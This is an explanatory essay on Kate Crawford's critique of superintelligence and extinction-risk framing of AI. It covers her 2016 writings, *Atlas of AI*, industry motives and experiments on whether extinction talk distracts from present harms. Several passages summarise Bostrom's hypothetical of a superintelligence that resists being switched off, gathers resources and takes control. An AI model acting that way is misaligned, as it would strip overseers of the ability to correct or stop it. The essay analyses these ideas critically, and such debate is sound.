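# Kate Crawford's critique of AGI and existential-risk framing of AI

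## Who is Kate Crawford, and what did she say about superintelligence in 2016?

Kate Crawford is a scholar of the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) and a critic of the view that its greatest danger is a machine that escapes human control. Since 2016 she has argued that this view makes AI look magical, serves the companies that build it, and distracts from the people AI already harms. She first made the case, in a more limited form than she does today, in an op-ed in June 2016 and a comment in the journal *Nature* that October.

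Crawford came to AI through "big data", the early-2010s enthusiasm for drawing conclusions from huge records of what people do online and on their phones. She wrote *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012) with the researcher danah boyd, and published *The Hidden Biases of Big Data* alone a year later. The second piece includes an example that anticipates much of her later work, a Boston phone app that detected potholes from the jolts of passing cars. Poorer and older residents were less likely to own smartphones, so the app collected less data from their streets. A city that relied on it alone would have sent its repair crews to younger and richer neighborhoods, even if nobody intended that.

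By 2016 Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. The next year she co-founded the AI Now Institute, a New York University centre for research on AI's social consequences, which officially launched that November (AI Now Institute, 2017). Her book *Atlas of AI* (2021) describes AI as an extractive industry that relies on taking data, human labour and natural resources. She also leads Knowing Machines, a group of scientists, artists and legal scholars who investigate how developers train AI systems.

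Crawford most likely holds three posts: professor at the University of Southern California (USC), visiting chair of AI and justice at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, and Senior Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. The 2026 biography on her own website omits the Microsoft post. The Weizenbaum Institute (2026), a Berlin research centre that made her a fellow for August, lists all three, and undated staff pages at Microsoft Research and USC also list the Microsoft post. Whether she still works for Microsoft has some bearing on her argument, part of which concerns who pays for the debate about AI.

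### The fear she was answering

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or its future is permanently ruined, and in this debate the feared cause is losing control over AI. A permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

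The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, brought these ideas to a wide readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine about as able as its designers could work on improving its own design, and might quickly go from human level to far beyond it. Such a machine would not necessarily have good values, because a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, even a trivial one such as making paperclips. Nearly every goal would also give it reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from interfering. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals might therefore take control and keep it, leaving people no second chance to get its goals right. Bostrom concluded that researchers should work out how to control such a machine before anyone can build one.

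Some rich people in technology agreed. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book in 2014. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, a few of them on nearer-term questions such as autonomous weapons. In December Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, with pledges of $1 billion. The reasoning was that the control problem might take decades to solve and nobody knew when the machines would arrive, so it made sense to start early.

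### The op-ed of June 2016

Crawford responded to warnings about superintelligence in *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times on 26 June 2016. She begins by naming Musk and Bostrom and noting that their warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She then calls the worry "hand-wringing" and "a distraction" from the problems AI causes now. She argues that these problems may already be deepening inequality at work, at home and in the courts.

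That opening contains two claims. The first is that present harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination, exploited labour and surveillance, are real and serious. The second, the distraction claim, is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Nearly everything after the opening supports the first claim.

Crawford begins with errors in consumer products. In 2015 users found that Google's photo app had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Nikon's camera software had wrongly detected blinking in photos of Asian people, and Hewlett-Packard's webcam software had trouble recognising people with dark skin. Crawford traces such errors to training data. The software learns from examples that engineers choose, and if most of the faces in those examples are white, it will do worse on nonwhite faces.

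In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants had a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants had a low score.

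Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, and that this was the right test of fairness. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can pass both Northpointe's test and ProPublica's.

Crawford also points to forecasting software that sends police to past crime "hot spots". More patrols there produce more recorded offences, which feed into the next forecast. She cites Amazon's same-day delivery service, which had excluded predominantly Black neighbourhoods in several American cities, and a study that found Google showed advertisements for highly paid jobs to women less often than to men.

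The cases vary in severity. A webcam that fails to find a face is an insult and a nuisance, while a wrong risk score can help keep someone in jail. Some barely involve AI in today's sense. COMPAS, for example, worked from a questionnaire and criminal records. None of the cases depends on a highly capable machine. Bostrom worries about a system that is extremely good at pursuing the wrong goal, whereas Crawford's examples involve ordinary software doing mediocre work on people who have little means of objecting. Evidence about one of these problems is therefore of rather little use in judging the other.

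The piece takes its title from Crawford's closing point, that the people talking loudest about superintelligence are affluent white men. For them, she writes, the biggest threat is perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", but for people who already face marginalisation or bias, "the threats are here." The blog Boing Boing reprinted the passage.

### A research programme for the near term

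Eleven days later, on 7 July 2016, Crawford co-chaired the AI Now symposium in New York, a conference on the questions she wanted people to ask. Her co-chair was Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research Group. The symposium was the last of four workshops that the Obama White House convened on the future of AI. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts attended a closed workshop during the day and a free public programme in the evening.

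The organisers limited the symposium to decisions of the next five to ten years and to the themes of inequality, health, labour and ethics. Speakers discussed topics such as consent to the use of data and what to do with footage from police body cameras. The time limit all but excluded superintelligence. AI researchers surveyed by Bostrom and Vincent Müller a few years earlier had typically given an even chance of human-level machines by about 2040 to 2050. NYU Law reported in *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) that Crawford asked in her remarks who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they work, and who would face the risks.

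The *Nature* comment, *There is a blind spot in AI research*, appeared on 13 October, the week the White House published its report on the workshops. Crawford wrote it with Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. The blind spot, Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote, was that researchers had no agreed way to assess AI's lasting effects on the people subject to it, even though hospitals and courts were already using it. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had joked that the trouble with computers was that they were stupid and had already taken over the world.

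Crawford and Calo sort existing responses to AI's social effects into three kinds. Under "deploy and comply", a company releases a system, follows the rules and fixes problems that embarrass it, as Google did after the gorilla labels. Under "values in design", developers ask future users what they care about and build accordingly, but everyone assumes the system will go ahead, so nobody is well placed to decide against it. The third kind is the thought experiment, which includes both the machine that destroys humanity and the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Commentators were applying the trolley problem to driverless cars. Crawford and Calo object that it offers little help with larger questions, such as whether the money for these cars would do more good in public transport.

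This is milder than the op-ed. The line under the headline describes fears about the future as "distracting researchers", but in the text Crawford and Calo call all three approaches valuable, though insufficient even together. They object that the "robot apocalypse" had dominated public debate and framed the moral questions narrowly, but they do not call it false. They also don't keep the two subjects entirely separate, since one of their examples of corporate compliance is a "red button" that would let researchers halt an AI system slipping out of control. The paper they cite for it is by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

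Crawford and Calo propose what they call social-systems analysis. It would consider how an AI system might affect everyone it touches, at each stage from conception and design through deployment and regulation, and it would draw on law, sociology, anthropology and history as well as computer science. In practice, much of this means asking where the data came from. For example, Chicago's police had used an algorithm to pick out the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. Jessica Saunders and colleagues had just found that the programme brought those people more police attention without reducing violence. A social-systems analyst would look into the history of policing behind the records, consult residents, and ask whether the department used similar tools to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

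In another example, from medicine, researchers trained a model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were in danger, and it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had survived because the hospital knew they were in danger and sent them straight to intensive care, but the records showed only the good outcomes, not the reason for them. Crawford and Calo write that the system "instructed doctors" to send such patients home. That overstates what happened, because the researchers noticed the rule and kept the riskier models away from patients. The example still illustrates Crawford and Calo's method well, because only someone who knew how the hospital worked could have explained the mistake.

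They also point out that people have unequal access to explanations. Wealthy investors can expect a financial adviser to explain a decision made with an algorithm, while a low-income loan applicant may never learn why the lender refused.

### Speakers and claims

None of this shows that Bostrom was wrong, because a fear can be justified no matter who voices it. To reject his argument, a critic has to reject one of its steps, such as the claim that machines could greatly surpass people or that capable systems would resist correction. Crawford does not dispute those steps in her 2016 pieces, but she does later, when she calls superintelligence a myth. Her contrast between affluent men and everyone else also fits the danger poorly, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the people in her examples too, and poorer people rarely come out of smaller catastrophes better than richer ones.

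Her point is stronger as a claim about priorities. People notice the risks that could affect them. Someone who will never be scored by a court or turned away by a lender sees few of AI's everyday failures, and may sincerely conclude that the only serious danger is one large enough to threaten him too. If people like that also control the money, they will fund research on the dangers they see. Musk's $10 million reflected one man's judgement, and no defendant in Broward County had a comparable sum to spend on checking COMPAS. Her questions at the symposium about who decides and who faces the risks make much more sense as part of this claim than as a verdict on Bostrom.

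Read this way, the argument gives a reason to suspect that present harms got too little money in 2016. It doesn't show how much they should have received, or that the money should have come from research on superintelligence. Showing that would require comparing how likely and how bad each harm is, and how much research could do about it, which Crawford did not attempt. In *Nature*, she and Calo ask only that governments, foundations and companies invest much more in the work the article describes.

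The two causes also may not have been competing for the same money. The New York symposium had support from Google Open Research and Microsoft Research, according to Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues*. The Future of Life Institute, which had distributed Musk's grants, was also writing about programs that predict who will commit a crime, and called the federal system "woefully unprepared" for such changes. Both sums were very small compared with commercial spending. Crawford and Calo mention that the head of IBM saw a $2 trillion opportunity in AI over the coming decade.

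## Why does she say superintelligence is a myth?

In 2016 Crawford complained that superintelligence got too much attention. Five years later, in *Atlas of AI*, she attacked the idea of intelligence behind it. She argues that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent", and begins with the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, exhibited a stallion named Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. If someone asked for two plus three, Hans tapped his hoof five times. He also spelled out words, with a number of taps for each letter, and could work out which number minus nine leaves three. A commission that included a zoologist, a vet, a cavalry officer and a circus manager examined him and found no trick. But Hans rarely answered correctly when the questioner stood far away or didn't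 know the answer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst eventually found that as the taps reached the right number, questioners very slightly changed their posture, breathing and expression, most of them without realizing it, and this prompted Hans to stop.

Machine-learning researchers tell this story as a warning that a program may do well in training for the wrong reason, like the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk. Crawford also finds two myths in the public's excitement about Hans, and thinks AI researchers have inherited both.

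Crawford describes two myths about intelligence. The first is that a nonhuman system, whether a horse or a computer, is an analogue of a human mind, so enough training or money will produce humanlike intelligence. She objects that this ignores how people think with bodies, among other people and in particular surroundings. The second is that intelligence exists naturally, apart from society, history and politics. The reputation of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, depended on scientists, school officials, newspapers and a paying public. They admired his schoolroom arithmetic but gave him no credit for his patience or his skill at communicating with another species. Crawford adds that people have used the concept of intelligence to justify slavery and eugenics, so she distrusts anyone who treats it as a neutral measurement.

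Crawford argues that AI is not artificial because it consists of minerals, fuel and a great deal of human work. She says it is not intelligent because AI systems are "not autonomous, rational, or able to discern anything" without extensive training on data, or rules and rewards that people set beforehand. This is a weaker claim than saying AI is not intelligent, because a system that needs long training to discern things can still discern them, much as a trained radiologist can.

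Her argument also continues an old debate. At a 1961 lecture series at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that there was no real difference between human and machine tasks, though some would take longer to formalise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that the brain might not work like a computer at all. He later argued that human skill relies on much that nobody can make explicit, whereas a computer needs everything spelled out. This was a strong objection to the AI of the time, which mostly followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. It has less force against deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns patterns from examples without anyone writing down the rules.

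### Enchanted determinism

Another problem is that the developers of deep learning systems often can't explain why they work. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) collect remarks by experts who describe deep learning in terms of magic. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, called it "a kind of magic". Ali Rahimi of Google compared it to alchemy, as Dreyfus had done with the AI of the 1960s.

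The sociologist Max Weber called the modern world disenchanted because people had stopped believing in mysterious forces and assumed that calculation could in principle master everything. Deep learning fits this description badly because it is pure calculation, yet mysterious to the people who work on it. Alexander Campolo, a historian of technology, and Crawford use "enchanted determinism" for a way of talking that presents deep learning both as magical, beyond what science can currently explain, and as able to find patterns that reveal who people really are. Unlike ordinary hype, which covers for products that don't work, enchanted determinism arises when a system succeeds, at least by its engineers' own measure.

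"Enchanted Determinism" describes how AI developers can gain what its subtitle calls "Power without Responsibility". A developer shows that a system beats people at some kind of classification. Nobody knows how it does so, but its accuracy seems reason enough to use it. If the system then harms someone, its makers can say they couldn't have known it would. The person harmed can't dispute the system's reasoning because they have only a score. Campolo and Crawford think research on explaining such systems helps only somewhat, because explanations tend to arrive after the harm and researchers disagree about what counts as one.

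Campolo and Crawford's best example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, who trained software to guess sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. It was right 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women, while human judges managed 61 and 54 per cent. Each test compared one gay and one straight person, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. In an ordinary crowd, where most people are straight, the same software would mislabel many people. Wang and Kosinski could not say for certain what it had picked up. They suggested that faces contain information the human brain can't perceive, and called their results consistent with a theory that hormones before birth shape sexual orientation. Campolo and Crawford object that Wang and Kosinski offered consistency with a theory in place of evidence for a biological mechanism. Dating photographs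 also show how people choose to present themselves, so the software may well have been reading those cues, as Hans did.

Campolo and Crawford's treatment of games is less convincing. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators called one of its moves beautiful and Lee said he was speechless. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later described the chess of a successor program as "chess from another dimension". Campolo and Crawford answer that AlphaGo was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale far beyond human play. They wrongly say that it analysed every possible move, which would be hopeless in Go. It used neural networks to choose the few worth examining. More importantly, knowing how a program wins doesn't make it any weaker. "Superhuman" is an accurate word for a program that beats the best human players at Go, even if it is a dubious one for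 software that guesses at people's private lives.

Admitting ignorance doesn't always help a developer escape blame, either. Russell is one of the best-known scientists who warn that people could lose control of AI. Because nobody can explain these systems, someone with that worry has a reason to keep them out of important jobs.

### The utopian and the dystopian

In the conclusion of *Atlas of AI*, Crawford applies the idea of enchanted determinism to the debate about AI's future. In her account, utopians offer computation as the solution to every problem, while dystopians blame algorithms for bad outcomes as though they were independent agents. In the extreme dystopian view, a superintelligence dominates or destroys humanity. She calls the utopian and dystopian views "metaphysical twins" because each "locates power solely within technology itself". Both let people ignore austerity, racial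 inequality and the exploitation of workers. She adds that people who fear domination by a future machine rarely notice how many people computer systems already dominate.

This is a good description of how some people talk about AI, as if the technology were inevitable and the only question were whether to be glad about it. But it is a poor refutation of Bostrom, because Crawford does not argue in the passage that superintelligence is impossible. Also, someone who expects companies to build a dangerous machine because they are competing for profit is attributing power to the companies as well as to the machine.

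Crawford came closer to Bostrom's actual argument in December 2021, in a paper from Harvard's ethics centre. Her six co-authors included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Glen Weyl, the political philosopher Danielle Allen and the computer scientist Michael Jordan. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) rejects autonomous, human-level AI as a goal. It criticises what it calls "actually existing AI", the vision it finds in the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. In that vision, progress is measured by competition with people, and machines are valued for working without them. The paper argues that in practice this concentrates money and decisions in very few hands. It cites Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which then had about 150 staff, and estimates that this was about as much capital per person as the Soviet state planning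 agency directed in 1975.

Their case against building AI to compete with people is mainly economic. Engineers who aim at whatever people can already do will produce substitutes for workers, often where a machine has no real advantage, and neglect tools that would make workers more productive or create new kinds of work. Their objection does not extend to powerful software as such, and they praise AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because computers were already better than people at the task and the results help medical researchers.

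Siddarth and colleagues argue against autonomy on the grounds that intelligence belongs mostly to groups and cultures. Early humans with modern anatomy improved their stone tools very slowly until they had institutions for communicating and remembering together. Siddarth and colleagues therefore doubt that intelligence is a single general quality, and they think this undermines Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal. But the thesis requires only that being good at reaching goals does not ensure having good ones, which human history amply supports. It could hold even if intelligence isn't one thing that a test could measure. And if intelligence does belong to groups, a thousand copies of a model that share their work might have it too.

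Siddarth and colleagues reply to Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment by drawing on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. A system that optimises such a measure hard enough will produce something nobody wanted. They accept that this is a serious danger for systems that pursue ambitious goals on their own with few limits, and conclude that developers should build limited systems and embed them in human institutions. They find it absurd that the same people call for autonomous machines and name them as the greatest long-term risk.

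The paper Crawford signed accepts a good part of the existential-risk argument. It says, in effect, that a powerful autonomous optimiser would be dangerous and that nobody should make one, and many people worried about extinction would agree. It also lists the AI safety and existential-risk community among those working on the problems of autonomy, but warns that such work may lend respectability to the project it is trying to restrain.

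### What the danger requires

These writings tend to blur three claims: that AI does not think as people do, that its effects depend on who controls it, and that it will not become vastly more capable. Crawford offers a good deal of evidence for the first two but very little for the third, even though the idea of superintelligence is about capability.

To be dangerous in the way Bostrom fears, a machine needs to be very capable and have badly aimed goals, but it doesn't need to resemble a person. Even a chess program, which steers the game towards checkmate without wanting anything, has a goal in this sense. Bostrom's paperclip maker is very unlike a human mind. If AI did think as people do, there would be somewhat more reason to hope that it would share human values.

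Campolo and Crawford describe an experiment that illustrates this. Researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that no person would notice, and image-recognition software then identified the animal as a gibbon, with high confidence. This is good evidence that the software did not recognize pandas the way people do, and a reason to worry about giving such software important work, because people will not foresee its mistakes.

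Crawford's emphasis on the material side of AI suggests a better objection, though she does not put it quite this way. AI depends on power stations, chip factories and large numbers of workers, so it ought to be easy for people to stop. This counts against stories in which a program simply escapes onto the internet. But dictators also depend on people, such as farmers and soldiers, who often find them very hard to remove. The companies and governments that come to rely on an AI system may also be the least willing to switch it off, which is roughly what Crawford would predict.

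### "Topped out"

Crawford did once speak about the limits of capability, when an audience member at her December 2024 lecture in Melbourne asked whether AI was poised for failure (State Library Victoria, 2024). She said that a debate had just begun over whether making language models ever larger had "hit a wall", and that the approach "has really kind of topped out". She expected the wave of error-prone chatbots to die down and new architectures to follow, perhaps with some return to expert systems, the older programs built from explicit rules. She was partly reporting a debate among technologists, and she was predicting a change of method more than an end to progress. She also said that the data centres would remain because companies had spent too much money on them.

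AI capability kept rising. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, on tasks that mostly involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows no plateau either. Its top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record from 169 to 174.

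Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also released a proof that month of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude, and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result bears directly on the comparison with Clever Hans. Pfungst exposed Hans's cueing by using questioners who did not know the answer, and in this case no questioner knew it, so nobody could have given it away by a change of expression.

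Crawford could fairly reply that the proof was a social achievement. Claude learned from the writings of generations of mathematicians, other people had built Lean, and Alpöge guided the approach. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." This supports her view that intelligence is never the work of an isolated mind, but it doesn't support the idea that AI only returns what people have put in.

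Her prediction about methods was somewhat more accurate. Developers stopped relying on size alone and turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and to giving models more time to work on each one. But these were still language models, and expert systems did not come back. AI's progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is coming. Proofs and software suit AI unusually well because a computer can check the results, and progress on less clearly defined tasks is harder to measure. But AI has kept improving, so a plateau is not a valid reason to dismiss the danger.

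### Politics without the plateau

Crawford's political claim, that AI's effects depend on who controls it, does not require AI to be weak. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who share much of her outlook, show this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Like Crawford, they reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI and the notion that it determines its own future. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal. They think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent, but they plan for a world in which AI is "far more advanced than it is today" and do not claim that progress will stop there.

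Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt them. These steps move at different speeds, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades even if the inventions come quickly. In the meantime, they expect people and organisations to keep control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. If they are right, the harms will probably resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. Crawford could agree with nearly all of this without relying on the slogan about intelligence.

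In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) adapt the same view to the advances of 2026. They call advanced AI transformative but still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They call the opposite belief, that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, technological determinism, the same charge Crawford had made five years earlier. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is only one of the defences they want, and they say the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover.

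If anything, Crawford's political claim gets stronger as AI gets more capable. If a machine can do a skilled worker's job for a day without help, its owner no longer needs the worker, so it matters a great deal who the owner is. Ownership would hardly matter if the machine produced only errors. A critic who insists that AI is mere statistics therefore gives up the best reason to care who owns it.

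Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that much of the left has done something like this, ceding the debate about AI's future to the right by mocking or ignoring the technology. Crawford does not ignore AI, but readers who take her slogan literally could easily end up doing so.

The political claim assumes that somebody remains in control. Narayanan and Kapoor state this openly when they call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". Bostrom argues that people could lose control of a sufficiently capable system. Analyzing who owns the system does not answer his argument, but it does help explain how that loss of control might come about, since companies and governments decide what to build, how fast, and how much to let it do unsupervised.

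## Does talk of extinction serve the industry and hide present harms?

In 2016 the rich men Crawford criticised were mostly paying for research on superintelligence, but by 2023 several of them were selling AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic signed it. Crawford could now ask why people would build something they said might kill everyone.

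She first restated the distraction claim in a 2023 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, *To Solve the AI Problem, Rely on Policy, Not Technology*. She said people were treating large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as almost a superintelligence. She called the attention to AGI "an enormous distraction" from how these systems work, their technical errors, and the harm they could do in hospitals, schools and courts. She also blamed enchanted determinism for weak regulation, arguing that people who see AI as magical tend to assume nobody can regulate it.

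In 2024 the cardiologist Eric Topol asked Crawford on his podcast, *Ground Truths*, how she reconciled her criticism with her job at Microsoft. She called herself a "technology realist" and said that neither "AI doomerism" nor "AI boosterism" helps people. Doomerism is the belief that AI will probably bring catastrophe, and boosterism is the belief that it will bring great abundance.

Crawford made this argument most harshly in her Melbourne lecture that December. According to the machine-made transcript from State Library Victoria, she said that Musk, Altman "and their ilk" describe superintelligent machines as the biggest threat from AI while trying to build and profit from AI as quickly as possible. She asked the audience who these men thought would save everyone, and answered, "It's them." She called this not just self-serving but "a very dangerous ideology" that distracts people from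 immediate harms while technology billionaires gather money and political power.

That lecture is her latest known statement on extinction. In March 2026, she spoke at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Ahmed (2026), in *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*, reports that she doubted comparisons between agents and human intelligence and worried about the use of agents in war, but reports no comment from her on extinction.

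In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) also objects that technology's "prophets" present themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from their creations. After a new round of warnings in September 2026, Lennard (2026) complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons.

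The argument combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that people who warn of extinction profit from doing so, that their warnings distract from present harms, and that the warnings help companies avoid regulation.

### Who profits from a warning?

The AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, makes the fullest case about the industry's motive. In 2025 it described the promise that AGI is always just around the corner as a sales pitch. Building ever larger models takes enormous amounts of money, which investors will provide only if they expect something extraordinary. The institute cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. It also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which failed to meet its own goals after the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on it, partly out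 of fear that Japan would dominate AI.

AI Now argues that warnings of extinction often have the same effect as the industry's sales pitch, because they too describe flawed systems as all-powerful. It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something brings it more attention. A company that says its product might overpower humanity also implies that it is extremely capable.

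In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and five colleagues (2025) doubt that warnings of extinction drew investment into AI. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not disinterested. They note that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They also point out that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. The tobacco comparison is imperfect, because admitting that cigarettes cause cancer does not make them sound more useful, whereas describing an AI system as frightening does make it sound powerful.

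The profit motive is least able to explain warnings from people who gave up jobs in the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. He has put the odds of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) reports the resignation in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, along with an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Hubinger has a stake in the company's success, but telling the public that his industry may kill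 them is an unlikely way to protect his salary.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety organised a statement against Anthropic, one of the companies whose chiefs had signed its 2023 statement. The new statement, published on 18 November 2026, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported this in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Not everyone signed out of fear of extinction, since the signers included people who want AI to advance faster and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed such fears. Still, a campaign meant to promote AI companies would be unlikely to attack one of them just before it sold shares to the public.

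The statement makes nearly the same complaint as Crawford's lecture, so critics are no longer the only ones raising her paradox. Some of the people most worried about extinction also reject the idea that those building AI should be the ones to rescue humanity from it.

The effect of extinction talk may matter more than the motive behind it. AI Now says that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, which can be true even if they are all sincere. OpenAI's founders shared the fear of superintelligence and set out to develop AI more responsibly than others would. Some of their staff later left to found Anthropic, also in the name of safety, and two companies were then racing where there might have been none. Sincerity can even make the problem worse, because people who believe their own laboratory is the safest have a moral as well as a financial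 reason to build advanced AI first.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, also thinks the chief executives Altman and Amodei sound like "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger", even though they are creating it. This objection is fair whatever their motives are. A person who believes his product may kill everyone owes the public an explanation of why he is making it, and "somebody else would" is a weak one.

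Crawford's own job at Microsoft shows the limits of judging an argument by who pays for it. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer when Topol asked her about working there. She replied that researchers inside companies must be able to speak freely, and that the job had taught her how AI systems are designed. Both are good reasons to listen to her, and they apply equally to Hubinger.

### What happens to attention?

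The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They trace the worry to Crawford and Calo's comment in *Nature*. They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In the last experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years, and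 how much it would matter.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

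One result does favour Crawford. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment had more participants and showed no such drop, so the result was probably due to chance, but Hoes and Gilardi rightly call the evidence on impact mixed.

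The experiments show that hearing about extinction does not make people stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. But five headlines are very little compared with years of news coverage. Rating scales also let people be extremely worried about everything, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and ministers have limited time, so the experiments do not show what editors and ministers will leave out.

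Some further evidence comes from outside the laboratory, most of it from 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October at the height of the extinction debate, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Google searches for prominent critics of present harms, and for organisations that study those harms, mostly held steady or rose after the spring's warnings. Meredith Whittaker, Crawford's co-chair in 2016, and Arvind Narayanan both gained Twitter followers faster than before. The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept making grants to groups working on present harms, and in November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work.

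The comparison people sometimes add with the environment is weak. Concern about climate change does not seem to have made anyone forget air pollution, but rich countries had already cleaned up much of their air before they worried about the climate. The other evidence is also weakened because ChatGPT increased interest in everything about AI, so attention to present harms could have grown even if talk of extinction was holding it back. The evidence supports little more than what Swoboda and colleagues conclude from much of it, that fears of distraction "may be overstated".

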